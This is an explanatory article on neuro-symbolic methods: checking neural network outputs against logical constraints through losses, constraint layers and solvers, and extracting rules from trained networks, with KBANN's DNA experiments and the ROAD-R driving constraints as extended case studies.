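# Checking neural networks against symbolic rules, and translating their internal states back into rules

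## Rules, internal states and the translation between them

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with explicit symbols and rules that people can read and computers can reason over. Some tasks have rules that no answer may break. For example, a program that recommends medicines must never prescribe two that are dangerous together (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026, *CASPER*). Such tasks need a symbolic consistency check, which tests whether the system's answers contradict the rules. People also want to know what a network has learned, but training leaves only a large array of numbers. Back-translation, which most researchers call rule extraction, turns those numbers into rules, or into a small machine or program that a person can follow. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews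 89 papers on rule extraction and traces the first method to 1988.

### Units, states, rules and constraints

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. The units between input and output are hidden units. A hidden unit's output on a given input is its activation, and the activations of all hidden units make up the network's internal state on that input.

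One common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative sum with 0. A network with a single hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand:

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and the output is 1 when h exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

For the input (1, 1), the sum is 1, so h and the output are both 1. For (0, 0), the sum is −1, so both are 0.

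Propositional logic combines statements that are either true or false using "and", "or", "not" and "if, then". A statement can be an inequality such as "x1 is at least 0.8", so the logic can describe a network's numerical values. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as an implication with a condition on the network's input and a conclusion about its output. The rule applies to the network if the implication holds for every possible input. An implication fails only where its condition is true and its conclusion is false. It holds trivially wherever the condition is false, so a rule can pass many tests in which its condition is never true.

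A constraint can have exactly the same form as a rule extracted from a network, but people impose it on the network because of what they know about the subject. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) uses the example of a network that labels photographs. If the network applies the label "shark", it must also apply "fish" and must not apply "trout". An extracted rule instead describes what the network does, whether or not that is sensible.

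A solver is a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, and gives an example if they can. To test a rule, the solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input that makes the rule's condition true and its conclusion false. If the solver establishes that none exists, it has proved the rule.

### Where a check can attach

Designers can apply rules to a network in four places: the training loss, a layer that alters the outputs, an outside program that accepts or rejects the outputs, and the internal states.

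Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that normally measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A designer can add a term to the loss that grows when the outputs violate a constraint. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) gives an example with three outputs, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, each read as the probability that a statement is true. If the constraint is "the first and the second but not the third", the probability of satisfying it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.192, and training can adjust the weights to raise it. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) derived a loss of this type and used it to learn from unlabelled images. This is possible because the loss can penalise a network for giving an image two labels at once, even when the correct label is unknown. The penalty acts only during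 training, and *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) notes that such penalties make violations rarer but do not rule them out.

The designer can rule out violations by building the rule into the network's final stage. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, compare this design with a penalty, using the example of an alarm that must sound exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. With the penalty, three networks separately predict burglary, earthquake and alarm, and their predictions may still break the rule on a new video. If the designer instead drops the alarm network and computes the alarm from the other two predictions, the results always follow the rule.

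Konathala and colleagues' CASPER is a constraint layer that does this for networks choosing among several values. Suppose a network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, while the constraint requires yellow. CASPER looks for a nearby set of probabilities in which yellow's is the highest. It averages the 0.3 and the 0.5, adds a small margin, and returns 0.405 for yellow, 0.395 for the colour that had 0.5, and 0.2 for the third. When there are many linked choices, CASPER handles them in order, after a one-time compilation that works out which values each choice leaves open for the next. On a benchmark of finding paths across 30 × 30 maps, Konathala and colleagues report valid paths in every case. Approximate methods found valid paths in fewer than 7% of cases, and earlier exact methods ran out of time. However, the layer changes only the network's output. In the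 colour example, the hidden units are still in the state that gave yellow 0.3.

An outside checker tests each finished answer without changing the network. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for this approach wherever people can state the constraints exactly, violations have serious consequences and checking takes little computation. Checking often takes much less computation than solving. For example, a program can verify a completed Sudoku grid in a number of steps proportional to the square of the grid's size, while finding the solution may take an exponential search. In their design, a network proposes an answer and a verifier tests it, with a conventional solver as a backup. Their best argument is that a network that is right 99.9% of the time gives its user no way to tell whether a particular answer is among the other 0.1%, while a checker does, at least as far as the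 constraints go.

Kong and colleagues doubt that layers can do the same job for large combinatorial puzzles. CASPER, published three months later, handles some of them, but part of the difficulty has moved into its compilation step, which is defined over every combination of the clauses that share a variable. Checkers are limited to constraints that a program can decide. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses symbolic checks where it can. To catch unsupported claims in free text, it uses partly neural methods, which offer no comparable guarantee.

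A rule can also concern hidden units. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extracts rules such as "if this unit is on and that one is off, the network outputs label 1". A loss, a layer and an outside checker work on outputs whose meanings the designers fixed in advance, such as "shark" or "fish". A hidden unit normally has no such meaning, so somebody has to translate rules about it. The exceptions are what Giunchiglia and colleagues call named neurons, internal units that the designers have given a meaning so that they can write rules about them.

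### What back-translation requires

The translator needs a vocabulary that links states to symbols. In the simplest scheme, each unit stands for one statement, which is true when the unit is 1 and false when it is 0. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a network of two such units, A and B, that always ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A and B have the same value in both states, so the network encodes "A if and only if B".

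That reading depends entirely on how states are linked to symbols. If any link is allowed, one can assign the models of any theory to the states a network settles into, so every network encodes every set of rules. The philosopher John Searle made the same point about brains and computers when he said that, under a loose enough interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. The usual reply is that a link counts only if it respects the system's own structure or its relation to the world. D'Avila Garcez and Odense concede that nobody has yet produced general criteria for this in neural networks.

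Most activations are not 0 or 1 either, so the translator has to divide a continuous range into pieces. *ERIC* (2020) calls this step quantisation and gives thresholding as the typical method. For the one-unit network, 0 is the wrong threshold, though it is a natural choice because a ReLU unit is "on" above 0.

The next element is a rule language. The one-unit network outputs 1 exactly when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, which can be written in one line if the language allows inequalities over several inputs. If each condition can involve only one input, as in "x1 is above 0.8 and x2 is above 0.8", each rule covers a rectangle, and no finite number of rectangles exactly fills a region with a slanted edge. Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, suits the hidden unit even better. One standard fuzzy version of "A and B" has the truth value max(0, A + B − 1), which is the formula for h when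 the inputs are between 0 and 1. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) builds on this correspondence to translate a network into an exactly equivalent formula, provided every unit meets certain conditions. When a method instead approximates an ordinary network after training, the resulting formula always differs somewhat from the network.

The gap between a network and the model extracted from it can be measured by fidelity, which *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) defines as the percentage of test examples on which the two give the same prediction. Accuracy compares predictions with the truth instead, so a faithful translation of an inaccurate network is also inaccurate. Agreement on outputs does not show that the rules and the network reach them in the same way. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable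 Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), which deals with tree ensembles rather than neural networks, calls this second kind of agreement internal fidelity and describes it as particularly hard to assess.

Finally, the rules have to cover the inputs. Wurm calls a rule set exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for every input, and proves that a finite set of the rule types discussed here, each with a condition on inputs and a separate conclusion about outputs, can completely determine a ReLU network with numerical outputs only if the network computes a constant. The proof uses a small region of inputs where the output varies and every rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout. The outputs in that region can be shifted slightly without breaking any rule. So no finite set of these rules determines the value of h, although two of them determine the final 0 or 1.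 For class labels, *NN2Rules* (2022) extracts a rule list that agrees with the network on every input, but a shorter, more readable list made from a subset of those rules loses some of the agreement.

### Fidelity and soundness in one unit

Suppose an extraction method tests the one-unit network on the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, then returns the rule "if h is above 0, the output is 1", with 0 as the prediction otherwise.

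| Input (x1, x2) | h | Network's output | Prediction from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Fidelity is 100% on the four original inputs, but only one of them meets the rule's condition. At (0.7, 0.7) the hidden unit is on, but its value of 0.4 is below 0.5, so the rule is false. The rule fails wherever x1 + x2 is above 1 and no higher than 1.5. If inputs are spread uniformly over the unit square, that region contains 37.5% of them, and fidelity drops to 62.5%. Among the inputs that meet the condition, the output is 1 only a quarter of the time.

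Soundness is the stricter property that a rule holds on every input in its scope. If the network only receives 0s and 1s, the four tests cover the whole scope and the rule is sound. The rule is not sound over the full square, which a solver would show by finding values for which x1 + x2 − 1 is above 0 but at most 0.5. This search can require a great deal of computation for larger ReLU networks; Wurm proves that the general problem is co-NP-complete.

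A sound rule can still describe the network poorly. "If both inputs are above 0.8, the output is 1" always holds, since h is then above 0.6, but it covers only about a third of the inputs on which the network outputs 1.

Unsound rules also turn up outside toy examples. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) examined a type of network that predicts missing facts in a graph of entities and relations. In its experiments, networks trained in the standard way provably had no sound rules of the kind under study, even with ideal training data. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) restricted the weights of related networks to be non-negative, which made it possible to extract sound rules. The restriction often caused little loss of performance. On three datasets, however, almost no rules of the simplest form studied appeared.

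### Three questions about a set of rules

Whether the rules are true of the network is the question of soundness. Whether they agree with each other is a question about the rules alone. Wurm gives the pair "if x is at most 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1", which clash at x = 0. No network can obey both, so an extraction method that returns them has made a mistake, whatever the network is like. The reverse inference fails, because rules can fit together perfectly and describe some other network. (Older papers muddy this by using "consistency" for something else again: El Mekkaoui and colleagues define it as whether rules extracted after different training runs give the same predictions.)

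Whether the rules meet people's requirements is separate from both. Suppose the one-unit network controls a valve, and its operators require an output of 1 only when both inputs are at least 0.8. An extraction method returns the rules "the output is 1 when both inputs are at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise." These rules are consistent, cover every input, and meet the requirement exactly. They also match the network over 91.5% of the unit square. Yet at (0.6, 1) the network outputs 1 and opens the valve. The correct rule, with its threshold at x1 + x2 = 1.5, would have exposed the fault.

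A check on extracted rules therefore establishes something about the network only if the rules are sound and the requirement follows from them. Consistency is not enough. The sound rule about inputs above 0.8 is consistent with the valve requirement but doesn't determine the output at (0.6, 1). Even a valid proof covers only the symbols in it, so a network can satisfy every constraint on "red light" while the unit with that name responds to something else.

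## KBANN: rules written into a network, trained and read out again

Hidden units are hard to translate in large part because they normally have no names. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin addressed this by naming the units before training. Their system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), builds a network from hand-written rules, trains it on examples, and converts the result back into rules. D'Avila Garcez and Odense call this loop the neuro-symbolic cycle. It can be repeated, using the rules from one network as the starting point for the next.

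Towell and Shavlik mainly wanted to correct rules. Experts can often write down rules that are roughly right, but correcting them by hand is slow, and a network that starts without rules needs a lot of examples. KBANN writes the experts' rules into the network so that it needs fewer examples, then uses those examples to correct the rules.

### From a rule to a unit

Each conclusion in the rule set becomes a unit, and each of its conditions becomes a link into that unit. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give a link the weight 4 if its condition must be true and −4 if it must be false. The unit subtracts a threshold of 4 × (P − ½) from the weighted sum of its inputs, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. It then applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

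In the rule "c if a and b and not d", two conditions must be true, so the threshold is 6. When a and b are true and d is false, the sum is 8, which is 2 above the threshold, and the unit outputs about 0.88. If d is also true, the sum falls to 4 and the output to about 0.12. The output is also about 0.12 if only a is true. The unit therefore behaves like the rule, except that it outputs about 0.88 for true and 0.12 for false instead of 1 and 0.

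If several rules lead to the same conclusion, satisfying any one of them should be enough to reach it. KBANN gives each rule its own unit and feeds these units into another with weights of 4 and a threshold of 2. It cannot feed all the conditions straight into one unit. Suppose one rule needs conditions 1 to 3 and another needs conditions 4 to 7. With equal weights, any threshold low enough to accept the first three conditions would also accept a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7, which satisfies neither rule.

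KBANN then adds inputs that are not in the rules but that an expert considers relevant. It also adds links with near-zero weights between neighbouring layers. These additions let training use facts missing from the rules. The network is trained by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error to adjust each weight. A network built from rules gives confident answers from the start, and the usual error measure makes only small corrections to confident answers, even wrong ones. Towell and Shavlik therefore replaced it with cross-entropy, which corrects confident mistakes more strongly.

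### Reading a unit as "M of N"

To get rules back out, Towell and Shavlik assume that every unit in the trained network is either almost fully on or almost fully off. Each unit is then a yes-or-no test of whether the weights of its active links add up to more than its threshold. The obvious method, which they call SUBSET, lists every combination of links that exceeds the threshold whether or not the other links are active. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of links. An earlier method of this kind, by Saito and Nakano, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one output unit.

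Many of those rules are slight variants of one another. Four separate rules may together amount to "A if at least three of B, C, D and not-E are true". Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, therefore search directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". This form includes ordinary "and" (M equals N) and "or" (M is 1).

Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, work through a unit Z that has seven incoming links and a threshold of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1. The method has six steps:

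1. Group links with similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight. Here that is 6.1 for A, C and F, and 1.1 for the rest.
3. Drop the groups that make no difference. The four weak links add at most 4.4. With one strong link on, the total is at most 10.5, which is too low, and with two strong links on it is already 12.2. The weak links can go.
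4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, using a steeper activation function that pushes units closer to 0 or 1.
5. Write the unit as a weighted rule: "Z if 6.1 × the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9".
6. Remove the arithmetic where possible: "Z if at least 2 of A, C and F".

In step 3, arithmetic alone rarely shows which groups can be dropped. When it doesn't, the method runs through the training examples with each group turned off in turn, and keeps a group only if turning it off changes whether a unit activates on at least one example. It can therefore discard a group that matters for an input outside the training set.

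Step 6 can also produce several rules. If four conditions each have a weight of 5.1, three others each have a weight of 3.5, and the threshold is 10, the unit is on when two of the first four are true, when one of the four and two of the three are true, or when all three are true. The method leaves the weights in place if removing them would take more than five rules.

### Promoters and splice junctions

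Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems about DNA, a sequence of the chemical letters A, C, G and T. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches just before a gene where an enzyme attaches to start reading it. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. An expert took 14 rules from the biological literature. The rules required particular letters in two regions, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene, and a suitable twist in the DNA, called its conformation. They were so strict that none of the 53 promoters satisfied them.

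Splice junctions are the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps when making a protein (exons) and the parts it removes (introns). This data set has 3,190 sequences of 60 letters each, and most of the experiments used 1,000 of them. The initial rules classified 61% correctly, largely because they labelled most sequences "neither". They found only 3% of the exon-to-intron boundaries and 40% of the intron-to-exon ones.

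The table gives the trained systems' errors on examples held out of training, measured before any rules were extracted from KBANN. The promoter figures come from Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier (1987), in *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)*, and the splice-junction figures come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)*.

| System | Promoter errors, out of 106 | Neither | Exon to intron | Intron to exon |
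|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 | 4.62% | 7.56% | 8.47% |
| Ordinary network | 8 | 5.29% | 5.74% | 10.75% |
| Nearest neighbour | 13 | 31.11% | 11.65% | 9.09% |
| ID3 (decision tree) | 19 | 8.84% | 10.58% | 13.99% |

On splice junctions, KBANN is only slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with an error rate of about 6.3% compared with 6.8% when the three classes are weighted by how common they are. The initial rules helped most when examples were scarce. Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower on both problems with small training sets, but the ordinary network was about two points better with the largest splice-junction set.

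The extracted M-of-N rules lost little of this accuracy. On unseen promoters, Towell and Shavlik found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the rules and the networks, while SUBSET and three methods that learn or revise rules without a neural network did significantly worse. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules matched the networks and two of the symbolic methods, and only SUBSET was much less accurate.

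The rules are also compact. A promoter network with about 3,000 links, built from 14 rules, became nine rules. SUBSET produced an average of 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. One initial rule required all six letters of CTTGAC, while an extracted rule requires any three of five of those letters. The conformation rules disappeared. A separate rule-revision program also dropped them, which suggests that the biological hypothesis behind them was weak. Towell and Shavlik admit that the new rules are "somewhat murky", since several still contain weights.

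Fidelity on the training examples was 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But when the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time on promoters and 31% on splice junctions. The promoter figure must rest on very few cases, because the network made few training errors, but agreement was also low on splice junctions.

Experiments on artificial problems suggest why. One problem is to detect whether exactly two of six features are present, which takes 15 ordinary rules but only one M-of-N rule ("at least two and not at least three"). Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN damaged versions of the correct rules and measured how many examples it needed to recover. In all but one of the cases they plotted, the extracted rules became perfect with fewer examples than the network needed. The network's remaining mistakes came from many weak links that reflected accidents of the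 training data, and extraction had deleted those links.

This helps someone repairing a rule set, but it is a serious drawback for someone checking the network, because the rules leave out the links that cause the mistakes. An inspector could approve all nine promoter rules without learning where the network goes wrong.

The same experiments showed that bad starting rules can do harm. For seven of the 15 damaged versions of the "exactly two" rule, the network could not learn even its training examples.

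### What a unit's name is worth after training

The extracted rules are readable because their terms, such as "minus 10 region", carry over from the original rules. These terms are reliable only if each unit keeps its meaning during training, and backpropagation doesn't ensure that. Suppose training changes the weights for "c if a and b and not d" from 4, 4 and −4 to 1, 8 and −1, with the threshold still at 6. The unit now turns on whenever b is true, whatever a and d are. An extraction method would correctly return "c if b", but the label "c" comes from the old rule, and the unit may now stand for something else.

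Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and judged that the units' meanings were usually quite stable. However, they note that if the initial rules lack a term the task needs, the network changes an existing unit to represent it. Spare hidden units would reduce the need for this, but they have no names. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) extract rules for such new features as well as revised versions of the old rules, though a person still has to work out what each new feature represents.

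Another option, described by Towell and Shavlik, is to add a penalty that grows as weights move away from their initial values. This makes the trained network easier to interpret but limits how far it can correct a bad rule.

Starting from rules also makes extraction easier, because training tends to leave the links in loose clusters of similar weight. The method's assumptions fail in a network that starts from random weights, and Towell and Shavlik limit it to networks built from rules.

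### Sound extraction and its price

M-of-N extraction does not produce sound rules in general, partly because it uses training examples to discard groups of links and partly because it assumes that units are fully on or off. For example, in a network with three layers of "and" units, each with two incoming weights of 4 and a threshold of 6, setting all the inputs to 1 produces outputs of 0.88 in the first layer, 0.74 in the second and 0.48 in the third. Rules based on the on-or-off assumption make the conclusion true, but the network's final output is below a cut-off of 0.5. The steeper activation function in step 4 removes the discrepancy, but the rules then describe the altered network.

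D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, took a stricter approach and proved that their extraction method is sound. The method also captures nonmonotonic rules, in which an additional fact can cancel a conclusion, as d does in "c if a and b and not d". In their experiments, the extracted rules had very high fidelity to the network.

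Even a single unit can require a very large number of sound rules. A sound rule has to list enough conditions to turn the unit on even when every other helpful link is off and every harmful link is on. If a unit has 20 equal positive weights and turns on when at least 10 inputs are active, a complete set of ordinary if-then rules needs one rule for each choice of 10 inputs, or 184,756 rules. The single rule "at least 10 of 20" can replace them all, but proving such a rule for a whole network can still take a great deal of computation.

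The list can be shortened either by deleting whole rules, which keeps the remaining rules sound but leaves some inputs uncovered, or by deleting conditions from rules, which keeps the coverage but can make a rule false.

Some methods test one rule at a time instead of listing them all. Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, developed validity interval analysis, which propagates a rule's conditions through the network as ranges of values. For the one-unit ReLU network above, this can prove the rule about inputs greater than 0.8 without sampling.

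Rules are also harder to extract from deep networks, because each layer's rules take their conditions from the layer below and errors accumulate on the way up. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, searched several deep networks for M-of-N rules that were both short and accurate, and generally found them only for the final layer, which chooses among the output classes.

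### When a network encodes a logic

KBANN's first stage builds a network that encodes the rules, but it is less clear what the network encodes after training. D'Avila Garcez and Odense use the term "strong encoding" for methods that write knowledge directly into the weights. These methods come with proofs that the network encodes the knowledge, but the proofs apply only before further training. That training can erase the knowledge, as it did with the conformation rules.

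They contrast this with classes of network that are equivalent to a logic whatever their weights are. A Hopfield network, whose units feed back into each other until they settle into a stable state, is equivalent to penalty logic, in which each statement has a weight that is the penalty for violating it. The network's stable states are those with the lowest total penalty among similar states. Training changes which statements the network encodes and how strongly, but it always encodes some set of them. The equivalence guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is easy to find or that its symbols stand for anything in the data.

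D'Avila Garcez and Odense therefore also require that the encoded knowledge represent concepts present in the data and that the network be able to use those concepts in learning. They add that knowledge the network could easily learn from the data is redundant.

KBANN's results fit this account fairly well. The promoter rules refer to letters at known positions and halved the number of errors. The splice-junction rules became redundant once there were enough examples. The account is harder to apply to intermediate units such as "minus 10 region", because the training examples don't include target values for them.

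### A 2026 version: from network to rules to network

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), started the cycle from a trained network instead of from expert rules. They trained small networks on a breast cancer data set and a diabetes data set. They then used a tool called PSyKE to fit a decision tree to each network's predictions, and each path through the tree became a rule. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) calls this approach pedagogical, because it uses only the network's behaviour, and calls KBANN's approach decompositional, because it uses the weights. A pedagogical method needs no named units, but its rules don't describe the network's internal states.

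The trees gave 14 rules for breast cancer and 31 for diabetes. Alsowail and colleagues removed rules one at a time and in groups, and ranked them by Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each member of a team contributes. Many of the rules were unnecessary, and some did harm.

| Data set | Original network | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
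| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

Alsowail and colleagues then compiled the selected rules into a new network with NeuralLog, a language for writing logic programs as neural networks. Each condition, such as "mean radius is above 16", is 1 if true and 0 if false. The network multiplies the conditions within a rule, and combines two rules for the same class as A + B − AB. Since every value is 1 or 0, these formulas are equivalent to "and" and "or", and the network computes exactly what the rules state. A comparison that jumps from 0 to 1 gives training no signal about which way to move its threshold, although the paper describes the layers as differentiable, meaning that training can pass corrections back through them. Alsowail and colleagues keep the rules fixed, whereas KBANN puts rules into a network so that training can change them.

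*Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability* (Mileo, 2023) proposes a validation stage in the middle of the cycle, where extracted knowledge would have to agree with common sense and expert knowledge before going into a new network. Alsowail and colleagues select rules mainly for accuracy and compactness.

Their guarantee that predictions follow the rules applies to the recompiled network. They say that the decision tree only approximates the original network, and they define fidelity but give no figure for it. The accuracies still limit what the fidelity could be, because with two classes the rules and the network differ on a case exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. For breast cancer, the four rules must match the original network on between 86% and 98% of the test cases. For diabetes, the range is 50% to 96%.

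## ROAD-R: traffic rules imposed on a driving model's outputs

Alsowail and colleagues compiled their network entirely from rules, so it follows them. A network that finds cyclists and traffic lights in video has millions of weights that nobody wrote as rules, so designers usually apply rules to its outputs instead.

In *ROAD-R* (2022), Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues presented the first public driving dataset with logical constraints. It builds on an earlier dataset, ROAD, which has 22 videos of about eight minutes each from the Oxford RobotCar dataset, according to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023). In each frame, annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave each box some of 41 labels: 10 for agents (such as "cyclist" or "bus"), 19 for actions (including the three traffic-light colours) and 12 for locations.

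The 243 constraints define which labels can go together in one box. Most of them, 214, prohibit a pair of labels. For example, a traffic light cannot be both red and green. Another 27 link actions and agents, such as the rule that anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The last two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which the constraints permit 4,985,868, or about one in 440,000.

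Few of these constraints are traffic rules in the legal sense. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians often don't. The constraints describe what can be true of a bounding box, so if a constraint is correct, any prediction that breaks it must contain a mistake.

### How often detectors break the constraints

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six then-current video detectors on the data without giving them the constraints. A detector gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and applies the labels whose scores exceed a threshold. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one constraint at a threshold of 0.1, and 99% did at 0.9. More accurate detectors did not necessarily have fewer violations. For example, RCGRU was more accurate than C2D but had more violations.

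At high thresholds, many of the violations probably come from boxes with no labels rather than from contradictory labels. Few labels pass a high threshold, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two constraints, the ones that require an agent and a location. The average prediction also broke about two.

At a threshold of 0.5, all six detectors also labelled some traffic light as both red and green. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows a case in which a detector correctly labelled a light as red and, one frame later, labelled it both red and green.

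The violation rate also depends on the detector and on what counts as one prediction. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor et al., 2024) used a different detector and counted each frame as one prediction, and 72.5% of frames contained a violation. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen et al., 2026) trained a network on eight-frame clips and found violations in 35% of its predictions.

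### A penalty and a layer applied to the same scores

Suppose a detector gives a traffic light a score of 0.6 for red and 0.7 for green. With a threshold of 0.5, it applies both labels and breaks the constraint.

One remedy is a training penalty such as the semantic loss, which treats the scores as independent probabilities. The probability that the light is both red and green is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the constraint holds with probability 0.58. The penalty is −ln 0.58, or about 0.54, and would be 0 if the constraint were certain to hold. This penalty pushes both scores down during training, and it pushes red slightly harder because lowering the weaker score reduces the penalty faster. The ordinary part of the loss still pulls each score towards the correct label.

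A smaller penalty does not always mean better compliance. Two scores of 0.51 break the constraint with a penalty of 0.30, while scores of 0.4 and 0.7 satisfy it with a penalty of 0.33. The penalty also acts only during training, so the network can still give a new image scores of 0.6 and 0.7, which break the constraint.

Fuzzy-logic losses are similar, but they measure how true the constraint is instead of how probable it is. "Not both" means "not red or not green". "Not red" has the truth value 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and "not green" has 0.3. Three standard versions of fuzzy logic combine these values differently, and the loss is 1 minus the result.

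| Version | Truth of "not red or not green" | Loss | Scores that training lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the larger of 0.4 and 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.6 | red only |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 (at most 1) | 0.3 | both equally |
| Product | 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58 | 0.42 | both, red slightly faster |

For this one constraint, the product version gives 0.58, the same as the semantic loss. With many constraints the two differ, because the semantic loss uses the probability that all the constraints hold at once, while the fuzzy losses score each constraint separately and then combine the scores.

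The other remedy is a constraint layer, which changes the scores themselves. A simple layer keeps the higher score and caps the other at 1 minus that score. Green stays at 0.7 and red falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Since the two scores now add up to no more than 1, they can't both exceed 0.5, whatever the image. The layer therefore guarantees compliance, which a penalty only encourages. In this example, though, the guarantee depends on the threshold, and an engineer who lowered it to 0.2 to miss fewer traffic lights would get both labels again.

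The semantic probabilistic layer, which Bortolotti and colleagues tested, works on combinations of labels instead of single scores. The scores above give probabilities of 0.12 for neither colour, 0.18 for red alone, 0.28 for green alone and 0.42 for both. The layer sets the forbidden 0.42 to zero and divides the rest by 0.58 so that they add up to 1 again. This gives 0.48 for green alone, 0.31 for red alone and 0.21 for neither, so the layer returns green alone. The semantic loss is meant to raise this same 0.58 during training. Like CASPER, the layer relies on compiling the constraints in advance, because there are millions of combinations, too many to list for every box.

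### Layers and solvers built for these constraints

In 2021, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz published a constraint layer called CCN, but it only accepts rules that contain at least one positive label. That excludes 214 of ROAD-R's 243 constraints, which have the form "not this or not that". In the original ROAD-R experiments, Giunchiglia and colleagues therefore used a solver to correct each finished prediction. The solver must satisfy every constraint but can change the detector's labels, with a penalty for each change, and it finds the permitted combination with the lowest total penalty. This problem can in theory take exponential time, but the solver needed only about a millisecond.

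The researchers tried several ways of setting the penalty for changing a label. The simplest gives every label the same penalty, so the solver changes as few labels as possible. Another multiplies the detector's confidence about a label by its average precision, a measure of how reliable the detector is on that label. The solver is then more likely to change labels where the detector has low confidence or is often wrong.

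CCN's successor, CCN+, can handle all 243 constraints. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) packages layers of this type as a software library. The user supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one requirement per line, and the library builds a layer that fits on top of any network. Users can include the layer during training or use it to correct the outputs of a finished model they cannot modify.

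NeuPSL, the system Dickens and colleagues used, also keeps the network and the constraints separate. It searches for labels that satisfy every constraint while staying close to the network's scores. In their driving experiment, they trained the network in the ordinary way and applied the constraints only when making predictions.

### Effects on violations and accuracy

The table compares these methods on ROAD-R using two measures of accuracy. The experiments used different networks and different ways of counting, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Frame mean average precision (f-mAP) runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector scores correct boxes above incorrect ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the network finds.

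| Method | Predictions that satisfy all constraints | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz loss (RCGRU) | no significant change from 8% or less | f-mAP 30.78 → 31.78 |
| Solver, fewest changes (RCGRU) | 100% | f-mAP 30.78 → 30.56 |
| Solver, weighted costs (RCGRU) | 100% | f-mAP 30.78 → 30.78 |
| Łukasiewicz loss and weighted solver (RCGRU) | 100% | f-mAP 30.78 → 31.81 |
| CCN+ layer, as reported for PiShield | 100% | f-mAP 28.8 → 30.3 |
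| NeuPSL | 27.5% → 100% | F1 0.457 → 0.461 |
| Semantic loss | 65% → 81% | F1 0.27 → 0.28 |
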